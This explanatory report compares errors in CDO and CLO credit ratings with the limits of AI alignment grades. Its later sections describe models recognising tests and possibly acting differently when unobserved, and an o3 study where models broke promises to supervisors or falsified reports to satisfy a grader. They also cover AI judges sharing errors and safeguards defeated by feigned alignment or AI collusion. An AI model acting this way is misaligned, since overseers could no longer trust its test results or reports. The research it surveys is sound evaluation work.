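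Analysts rating ABS CDOs started from those BBB ratings and then added a correlation error. Errors in default probability and correlation are hard to separate in principle, since a national fall in house prices both raises the number of defaults and makes them happen together. But the two are separate inputs to the CDO model, so it is possible to change one at a time.

Take a large CDO of BBB subprime bonds that pay nothing if they default, with a AAA tranche that attaches at 25%. In 2006 S&P gave such bonds a 0.488% chance of default within three years, and its original correlation was 0.3. The large-pool formula then gives the AAA tranche a 0.011% chance of failure, close to the 0.008% that S&P assumed for AAA. The table shows what happens with a correlation of 0.8, and with a default probability of 5%, roughly what Bank B's forecasts implied in 2005:

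| Default probability of the BBB bonds | Chance of failure at a correlation of 0.3 | Chance of failure at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.488% | 0.011% | 0.54% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 6.7% |

Correcting only the correlation makes the AAA tranche nearly 50 times as likely to fail, which puts it between BBB and BBB− on S&P's scale. Correcting only the default probability makes failure more than 200 times as likely, which is worse than BBB−. The lower row somewhat exaggerates the second error, because Bank B's forecasts covered the whole life of the bonds, not just three years. But either error alone was enough to make the AAA rating wrong.

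Once the slump came, these tranches would have failed whatever correlation had been assumed, because far more of the BBB bonds defaulted than a tranche with 25% subordination could withstand. But if the raters had assumed a realistic correlation from the start, almost none of a mezzanine ABS CDO would have qualified for AAA, and banks would have had little reason to build one.

Commercial pressure probably did not create the low correlation assumptions. Moody's and S&P chose their first figures in 2000 and 2001, when ABS CDOs were still a small business, having made up only 3% of the CDOs issued from 1997 to 1999. Fees and competition better explain why the agencies were later slow to revise those figures and matched each other's AAA ratings despite disagreeing about the risks.

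## What did the agencies and regulators change afterwards?

Moody's and S&P revised their methods for rating CDOs in 2009, and regulators in the United States and Europe wrote new rules for rating agencies over the next few years. Some of these changes made the assumptions behind the ratings harsher. Others required the agencies to disclose their assumptions, or were meant to make banks and investors less dependent on ratings.

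Most of the evidence about the results of these changes comes from collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs backed by loans to companies, usually heavily indebted ones. The market for ABS CDOs never recovered, but Cordell, Roberts and Schwert (2021), in *CLO Performance*, report that CLO issuance passed its pre-crisis peak in 2014.

### Harsher tests for company debt

Moody's acted first, in February 2009. Its new method for rating CLOs led the agency to put $100 billion of tranches on review for downgrade, excluding only the most senior AAA tranches, according to GlobalCapital's *Moody’s hits CLOs with $100bn global review for downgrade*.

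Moody's also increased its stress on default probabilities. The multiplier for Aaa tests was 1.5 before the crisis and 1.95 for CLOs by 2019, according to *Model risk in CLOs* (Bouveret, Fennell and Horri, 2020), a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the European Union. In the earlier example of a tranche that fails if four of ten independent bonds default, the larger multiplier raises the chance of failure from 1 in 220 to about 1 in 85.

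S&P followed in September 2009 with new criteria for CDOs of corporate debt. It raised the assumed asset correlation between two companies in the same industry from 0.15, the figure it had set in 2005, to 0.20, and between companies in different industries from 0.05 to 0.075. If the companies were also in different regions, the new figure was 0.05. For a large pool of loans that each have a 20% chance of default, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.075 raises the default rate in the 1-in-1,000 outcome from 44% to 50%. S&P also assumed that lenders would recover less on defaulted loans. It put 4,790 tranches worth about $578 billion on watch for downgrade, according to GlobalCapital's *S&P updates criteria, CDOs on negative watch*, and expected to lower the most senior AAA tranches of ordinary CDOs by one or two steps.

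S&P considered its new supplementary tests more important than the new correlations. A AAA tranche now had to survive the default of a set number of the largest borrowers, with only 5% recovered. The number depended on their ratings: two if they included the safest companies, six if they were rated BBB+ or lower. Tranches rated AA− or higher also had to survive the default of every company in the pool's largest industry, with 17% recovered, or pass a more detailed industry test.

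These tests need no correlation figure, so they still offer some protection if the correlation in the model is wrong. A well-spread CLO can pass the industry test easily, because a pool with 15% in its largest industry loses only about 12% of its value under the test. An ABS CDO with 90% of its pool in subprime bonds would have lost about 75% if the agency had counted those bonds as one industry, so a AAA tranche attaching at 25% would have failed. S&P did treat tranches of other corporate CDOs as a single industry when a CDO held a few of them.

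The agencies kept their basic models. In 2019, S&P and Fitch still simulated defaults with a Gaussian copula, and Moody's still used its binomial method for some CLOs. At every agency, one team rated the companies and another rated the CLOs that held their loans, much as separate groups had once rated mortgage bonds and the CDOs that held them.

Moody's has since addressed one weakness of the copula, its use of the same correlation for mild and severe downturns. *Rating Criteria, Risk Measures, and Risk Consistency* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 Moody's method in which the correlation between industries can be low, medium or high, with a probability for each.

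Suppose that each loan has a 20% chance of default and that a tranche fails if half of a large pool defaults. At an asset correlation of 0.10, the chance of failure is 0.39%. If the correlation is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, its average is still 0.10, but the chance of failure rises to 0.63% because the high correlation adds much more risk than the low one removes. An analyst who accounts for uncertainty about the correlation must therefore require more protection.

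### What the agencies must disclose

The SEC adopted new rules for rating agencies in September 2009 (Cleary Gottlieb, *SEC Takes Action on Credit Rating Agency Rules*, 2009). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further, requiring agencies to publish a form with each rating. For structured products, the form must cover the agency's assumptions about how far defaults are correlated. The agency must also name the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved false, and show their effect with examples. The SEC put these requirements into its rules in 2014.

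European law required agencies to distinguish structured ratings from others. Bouveret and colleagues describe this as a distinct rating scale, but the agencies kept the old letters and added "(sf)", for structured finance. Investors can tell from the marker that AAA (sf) and AAA may not carry the same kind of risk, but not that a AAA tranche is much more likely than a AAA corporate bond to fail in a severe slump, or how much more likely.

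A sensitivity analysis can give that kind of information by showing how a rating changes when one assumption changes. Bouveret and colleagues ran one on a hypothetical CLO with 100 loans in ten sectors. Each loan had a 20% chance of default within five years and a recovery rate of 50%. Under the Gaussian copula, a mezzanine tranche that absorbed losses from 20% to 40% of the pool was rated AAA if loans in different sectors were uncorrelated. Its rating fell to AA at a correlation of 0.01, A at 0.03 and BBB+ at 0.05. Raising the loans' default probability from 20% to 22% also lowered it to AA.

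(The paper calls these figures default correlations, but its copula results fit asset correlations better. At 0.2, the large-pool formula gives the senior tranche a 0.02% chance of loss if the figure is an asset correlation and about 0.6% if it is a default correlation. The paper's results are no higher than 0.06%.)

ESMA reviewed the three largest agencies in 2020 and found that they still did little sensitivity analysis of default correlation. When the pandemic began, the agencies published scenarios of how it might affect CLO ratings. Bouveret and colleagues objected that a few scenarios do not show how a rating responds as each input changes.

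### Relying less on the grade

The Dodd-Frank Act also required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and use other measures of creditworthiness. This could reduce the damage from a wrong AAA rating, since fewer institutions would have to buy or sell a security because of its rating, but it did not change the assumptions behind the ratings.

Ratings are still important. Cordell, Roberts and Schwert find that banks and insurers hold most AAA and AA tranches of CLOs, and they attribute much of the demand to capital rules that favour highly rated assets. AAA tranches of CLOs returned about 0.5 percentage points a year more than corporate bonds with the same rating and a similar maturity, which gives institutions that must hold AAA debt a reason to choose them. In 2020 the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which debt, including CLO tranches, its emergency programmes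 would support.

The European Union made issuers of structured products get ratings from two independent agencies. Bouveret and colleagues think this should reduce the risk of error, because the assessment then depends on at least two models. The record from before the crisis is discouraging, since most CDOs already had at least two ratings. Other European rules made issuers keep some of the risk and report on individual loans, which gives investors more information if they want to check a rating themselves.

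### Were the new correlations high enough?

*Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis* (Nickerson and Griffin, 2017) reports that the agencies assumed an average default correlation of 0.01 for CLOs before the crisis and 0.03 after it. The paper's own estimate is 0.12.

Nickerson and Griffin reached the higher correlation figure by allowing for two links between companies at once. The measurable risks that a rating model includes can worsen at different companies at the same time, and companies may also share a hidden risk factor, the "frailty" that Luo and colleagues modelled. Nickerson and Griffin calculate that the agencies understated the credit risk of CLOs by 26% because of the correlations they used.

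The difference between 0.03 and 0.12 looks small for any two loans. If each has a 20% chance of default, the chance that both default rises from 4.5% to 5.9%. The effect on a large pool is much greater. The table applies the one-factor copula to such loans and shows the largest AAA tranche that would survive a 1-in-1,000 outcome:

| Default correlation | Equivalent asset correlation | Default rate in the 1-in-1,000 outcome | Largest AAA tranche, 50% recovery | Largest AAA tranche, 40% recovery |
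|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 34% | 83% | 79% |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 47% | 77% | 72% |
| 0.12 | 0.23 | 76% | 62% | 54% |

Raising the correlation from 0.03 to 0.12 shrinks the AAA tranche by 15 to 18 percentage points of the deal. But actual AAA tranches were already smaller than the limits in the middle row, averaging 60.6% of the deal in a large sample of CLOs issued from 2014 to 2019. The agencies had probably made up for some of the low correlation with other assumptions, such as low recoveries and stressed default rates. On these rough figures, the AAA tranches were about the right size for a correlation of 0.12 if lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, and somewhat too large if they recover 40%.

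In 2017 the LSTA, the loan industry's trade association, defended low correlation assumptions in response to a press article. It argued that CLOs must lend to many different industries, so their loans are unlikely to default together. It also cited Bank of America research which found that, at historical recovery rates, no default rate could cause losses on AAA tranches. AAA tranches of CLOs typically have 35% to 38% of the pool beneath them, so they would take no losses even if every loan defaulted, as long as lenders recovered about 65%. Correlation is irrelevant under this argument only if recoveries hold up when every borrower is in trouble at once, which is doubtful.

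Cordell, Roberts and Schwert have a stronger argument for the ratings. They followed 2,131 CLOs from 1997 to early 2021 and found that the debt tranches defaulted much less often than corporate bonds with similar ratings. Only 0.23% of the investment-grade tranches issued between 1994 and 2013 had defaulted. They conclude that any mistakes in the ratings are "as yet unrealized", despite two economic crises. Years without defaults are weak evidence of low correlation, but this record includes 2008 and 2009, so it is much more informative than the record mortgage analysts had in 2005.

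### The 2020 downturn

The pandemic tested the revised ratings. Griffin and Nickerson (2020), in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, studied 1,185 CLOs with $591 billion of securities. Between March and August 2020, S&P and Moody's downgraded about a quarter of the loans in these CLOs by value, but only 2% of the tranches. Loan prices had fallen roughly in line with the downgrades, so the loan downgrades do not seem to have been too harsh.

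Moody's own disclosures implied that it should have downgraded more tranches. In its rating announcements, Moody's had estimated how far each tranche's rating would fall if the loans became riskier by a given amount. For a 15% increase in risk, these estimates implied a one-step downgrade for 29.2% of the Aaa tranches, but Moody's had not downgraded any of the Aaa tranches whose pools deteriorated that much. Across the whole sample, Griffin and Nickerson estimate that the disclosures implied downgrades for 9.2% of Aaa tranches by August.

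S&P's model gave a similar result. According to the deals' reports, 8% of AAA tranches could not withstand the model's scenario default rate in August 2020, yet S&P had not downgraded any of them or put any on watch. The proportion would have been 13.4% under the criteria S&P used before June 2019. S&P had consulted the market on the new criteria, and its *RFC Process Summary* (2019) says S&P made no substantive change in response to the comments.

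CLO managers also improved their results by trading. They replaced riskier loans with safer ones and moved into loans with less time to run, which have a lower chance of default under the agencies' models. If managers had not moved into shorter loans, 12.5% of AAA tranches would have failed S&P's test. If they had not sold risky loans, 17.25% of deals would have failed. Selling a risky loan can reduce the danger to investors, although the manager may have to accept a low price for it. The case for shorter loans is weaker, and Griffin and Nickerson see no clear reason why two consecutive three-year loans should be safer than one six-year loan with the same rating.

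In the published version of their paper, Griffin and Nickerson (2023) conclude that the agencies left the ratings of the upper tranches unchanged mainly because of the managers' trading and the agencies' use of considerations outside their models, not because of changes in correlation or protection built up before the pandemic. In October 2020, Moody's proposed a change that would raise the ratings of about 8% of some 7,000 CLO tranches by one step (*Global CLO Webinar*, 2020).

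The agencies' restraint in 2020 turned out well, since the AAA tranches kept paying. But the slump was short and governments supported companies heavily, so 2020 is poor evidence of how these tranches would do in a long run of defaults. The agencies also showed that they were willing to set aside the published sensitivities when these implied AAA downgrades.

### Loan obligations in 2026

No AAA tranche of a CLO has yet defaulted through a loss of principal. Pollanen (2026), in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, asks whether the available data could ever justify the near-certainty that the grade implies. Let π be the share of candidate tranches that would survive and τ the reliability that AAA promises. Let Λ be the chance that a sound tranche gets AAA, divided by the chance that an unsound one does. Bayes' theorem then requires

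Λ ≥ [τ / (1 − τ)] × [(1 − π) / π]

If half the candidate tranches are sound and 99.9% of AAA tranches are to be sound, a sound tranche must be about 1,000 times as likely as an unsound one to get the grade. Pollanen estimates that this ratio is between 50 and 300 for published credit risk models at strict cut-offs.

For today's CLOs, Pollanen assumes that 40% of candidate tranches are sound and that AAA means 99.99% reliable. The required ratio is then about 15,000, compared with the 80 that Pollanen assumes. The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the 40% figure, which is hard to reconcile with a record of no defaults. If the share were 99%, as Pollanen assumes for corporate bonds, the required ratio would be only about 100. An arranger can also raise the share of sound tranches by putting more protection beneath them.

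More worryingly, Pollanen reports that about 90% of outstanding US leveraged loans now lack maintenance covenants, which are promises to keep debt and earnings within set limits, compared with about 20% in 2007. Without them, a lender may have to wait until a company is in deeper trouble before it can act, and may then recover less. Most of the CLO record comes from loans with better protection. In January 2026, AAA tranches of CLOs paid 0.98 percentage points above their benchmark rate, while AAA corporate bonds paid 0.34 points above theirs. The benchmarks differ and CLOs are harder to sell, but investors do not treat the two AAA ratings as equal.

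Pollanen suggests that a rating report should give a tranche's chance of survival under several correlations. In an invented example, a tranche has a 99.99% chance of surviving at the historical average correlation, 99.5% at the historical maximum and 65% under severe stress. An investor could then see how much the rating depends on the correlation staying low.

Guo and colleagues propose changing what a letter rating measures. One of their proposed criteria uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, and combines the results from several economic scenarios. A tranche that fails only in a slump, but then loses nearly everything, would score worse on this measure than a bond with the same expected loss spread more evenly across outcomes. S&P and Fitch still rely mainly on the probability of default, and Moody's on expected loss, as they did before the crisis.

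## What do alignment grades assume about the conditions of testing?

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it behaves as the people responsible for it intend. An alignment grade is a score, letter or rank that summarizes how well a system did in tests of its alignment. Like a AAA rating, the grade is a useful forecast only if future conditions resemble those in which the evidence was collected.

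Most alignment grades concern large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Using a grade to predict a model's behaviour means assuming that the test inputs resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Relying on several models, judges or safeguards to catch one another's mistakes also means assuming that their mistakes differ.

### Grades of models

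AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chat models from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, testers send a model prompts and record its responses. Other AI models then flag responses that violate the benchmark's written standard. The share of flagged responses determines a grade from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each type of hazard.

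The grades mostly compare a model's safety with that of two reference systems, so an unchanged model could drop a grade if MLCommons adopted safer reference systems. MLCommons warns that the range of possible prompts is infinite and that automatic judging adds noise. Its published grades cover only English and French, and the first version left long conversations and images for later.

Developers also test their own models and publish the results in system cards, reports that accompany a release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs an automated behavioural audit in which AI investigators put a model through many invented situations and AI judges score the transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September it described Mythos 5.1 as a "slight regression" on overall misaligned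 behaviour.

An audit score ranks models on one collection of situations. Nobody drew those situations at random from real use, so the score doesn't estimate how often a model will misbehave in a year of use. The audited system may also differ from the product a customer gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

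### Grades of companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers instead of models in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The indicators cover topics such as governance, information sharing and plans for severe failures, and the final grades are averages of the experts' judgements.

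Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

A company's C+ is compatible with a "most aligned" result for one of its models. A company can lose marks for secrecy even if its model behaves well, and good governance does not guarantee a well-behaved model. The experts also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 or Mythos 5.2.

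### Rare failures and unfamiliar inputs

A safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day. Suppose a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen test queries without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 3,000 failures.

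In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query may get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query, even when none had appeared, and studied how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

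Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *c* + *d* log *n*

where *c* and *d* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor.

Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If *Q* is that chance, −log *Q* (using natural logarithms) falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. Another fall of a third gives 3.07, so one query in 10,000 should have at least a 4.6% chance. Repeating the step gives at least 13% for one query in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore provide evidence that much riskier queries exist, even if it produced no harmful answers.

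The researchers tried this on AI-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. They also gave a Claude model thousands of standing instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, which are those where no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one.

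Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Their method can correct for a test that is too small, but not for one that covers the wrong kinds of queries. They also checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries.

A newer benchmark, *PosteriorBench* (2026), compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour before release. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples responses until it has enough genuine examples and then trains the model on them. The rarer the behaviour, the more responses the baseline has to sample. A computer can recognise the benchmark's behaviours, such as profanity or switching language, from text patterns, but it can't recognise deception that way. *PosteriorBench*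 also kept the distribution fixed, as Jones and colleagues did.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on the AILuminate safety benchmark under standard use, but that safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A grade earned on ordinary prompts does not carry over to hostile ones. How much this matters in practice depends on how often hostile prompts occur, which neither set of results measures. MLCommons now has a draft benchmark that measures the drop in safety separately.

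### Can models recognise a test?

Even a test with realistic inputs can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually measure it by asking models to classify transcripts as one or the other. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

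In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues published the first systematic benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real use, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to 12 models, with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether someone needed the output or was only measuring performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

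The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's newest scored highest.

Some of the smaller differences may come from the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. Among the real transcripts, every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

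That second finding complicates an attempt to make tests more realistic. Researchers at OpenAI had proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last AI response and having the model being tested write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, and traces of the original writer still affected the scores.

By a rough calculation, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 could sort about 81% of test transcripts and 81% of real ones correctly, if its scores for the two kinds follow bell curves of equal width. If it misbehaved whenever it classed a situation as real, it would misbehave in 19% of tests and 81% of real uses. The testers would discover the problem but underestimate its frequency in real use by a factor of more than four. At an AUROC of 0.76, the rates would be 31% and 69%.

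Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether any model behaves like this. They asked the models directly, and a model might notice less when nobody asks. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The real conversations they used came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

### What recent system cards report

Developers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that such remarks were significantly more common in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but that the awareness had so far produced only "modest behavioral effects". The same month, Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the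 model did not always put into words.

Because a transcript may not reveal that a model suspects a test, researchers also examine the internal signals that accompany its output. In several studies cited by Li and colleagues, researchers altered the signals linked to test awareness, and safety-relevant behaviour changed as a result. This is stronger evidence than a remark in a transcript because it shows that test awareness can affect what a model does, though it doesn't show how much that awareness distorts any particular grade.

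For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine internal signals from the audit transcripts and a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

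Cheema rightly objects that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Awareness of a test might make a model more careful, which would make the audit score too favourable. Because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, it might also make a model careless, which would make the score too harsh. We can't tell from the 43% figure alone which is more common, but the figure does make it hard to treat the audit as a sample of the model's ordinary behaviour.

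### Siding with the grader

A model can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This may produce a model that does what graders reward instead of what its developers want. Its behaviour looks the same as an aligned model's as long as graders reward what the developers want.

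Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then took a coding test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

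The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of the model | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

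The late version kept its promise 91% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. It would have earned a good grade on an honesty test under those conditions, but the same version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the opposite documents. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, on average across 14 coding tests. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

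The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The researchers varied what the grader rewarded but not whether a grader was present, so the study does not show how the model would behave when nobody was checking.

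### Models and judges that make the same mistakes

Testers often use several AI judges, hoping that one will catch what another misses. AILuminate uses a group of them. Suppose three judges each get 10% of cases wrong and the majority decides. The majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases if the judges' errors are independent, but in 10% if they always err together, which is no better than using one judge.

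*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

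Some of the agreement beyond what random choice would produce may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and answer keys contain mistakes. Whatever the cause, the agreement still makes a second model less useful for catching the first one's errors.

Shared errors also distort grades when one model judges another. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80% of the questions, and a weaker model gets 60% right, all among those 80%. The judge gets the other 20% wrong, and so does the weaker model. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge marks another 12% of the weaker model's answers as correct and grades it at 72%. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the grades of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge, and gave more accurate models grades that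 were too low.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers used a measure that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 81.3% of the time. If two real models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, κ is about 0.52.

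Nine language models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar errors.

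These findings are correlations, and the researchers point out that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Both studies rely heavily on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning, and neither shows that models share errors about what counts as deceptive or harmful.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that using a variety of judges may not be enough to prevent shared errors. It compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automated judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. A second decision model, from another vendor, made correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded work. Shared training could explain this, but so could ambiguous criteria or disagreement among the human raters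 who supplied the correct scores, and the data cannot separate these causes.

### Safeguards with shared weaknesses

Developers rarely expect one alignment method to be enough, so they combine several. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if the safeguards always fail together. If one case in 1,000 involves a condition that defeats all ten, they fail together at least ten million times as often as they would if the failures were independent.

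Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment methods against seven general conditions in which a method might fail. These include sudden jumps in AI capability, systems that only pretend to be aligned during training, and collusion between AI systems. The table counts their verdicts:

| Method | Conditions in which it might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | 5 | 0 |
| Training on AI ratings | 6 | 0 |
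| Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate between AI systems before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Adjusting a model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains but does not act | 1 | 2 |
| Breaking tasks into parts that humans can supervise | 2 | 0 |

The first three methods fit easily into companies' current training, and they share five of the seven conditions. Combining them may therefore add less protection than combining three methods with separate weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations. The two methods that differ most from current practice, Scientist AI and breaking tasks into parts, share few weaknesses with the first three, but Dung and Mai expect them to be so costly that companies may not adopt them.

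Dung and Mai based the counts on reasoning about each method, not on observed failures, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some verdicts are debatable. For example, breaking tasks into parts carries no risk from deception or collusion in their table, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The counts also don't show how often a shared condition arises, or whether two methods would fail on the same case when it does. Dung and Mai left safety tests out of the comparison, so it remains open whether the tests behind a grade would miss the same failures as the training methods.

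## How far does the comparison between AAA ratings and alignment grades hold?

People who compare AI assessment with credit rating are usually thinking of the conflict of interest. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) examines plans for private organizations that would certify AI developers against governments' safety goals. Developers would usually choose and pay their certifier, so they could shop for a lenient one, as arrangers shopped for ratings. California's bill on these organizations became law in September, six weeks after Weil wrote that it had failed, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

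Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. The mortgage crisis counts against this idea, because AIG had its own capital at stake when it insured CDO tranches and still misjudged them. Weil accepts that bearing a risk does not guarantee good judgement, and that extreme but very unlikely losses barely affect a premium. AAA tranches were supposed to carry only losses of that kind.

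Others prefer a comparison with financial auditing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls it perhaps the closest analogy, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the history of auditing as both a model and a warning. The comparison suits the Future of Life Institute's grades for developers, because its experts do something close to what auditors do when they check a company's claims against existing records. A grade for a model is more like a credit rating, because it forecasts the model's behaviour and credit ratings are also forecasts.

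In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), compare risk models instead of incentives. They examine which of banks' methods for measuring credit risk work for AI agents. Vasicek's single-factor model still applies if the shared shock is an attack on many agents at once instead of an economic slump, but diversification does not work if all the agents run on the same underlying model.

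Neither Weil nor Nagaraj and Lee ask whether alignment grades depend on test conditions the way AAA ratings depended on correlation. That comparison is mostly inferred from the two records, and only parts of it can be attributed to an author.

### Where the weaknesses match

Subprime loan records came from years of rising house prices, and alignment tests also cover a narrow range of conditions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measured this narrowness for AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts averaged 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The tests clearly do not represent ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle the point.

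Companies being graded can also tailor their products to a known method. Arrangers ran the agencies' models and sized their tranches to match. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that competition over benchmark scores steers which AI systems developers build. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, add that AI companies help design and market the evaluations, so they have more influence over the method than arrangers usually had. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret. That would help, but Witt's defence of published methods applies here too, because outsiders cannot check secret prompts for mistakes.

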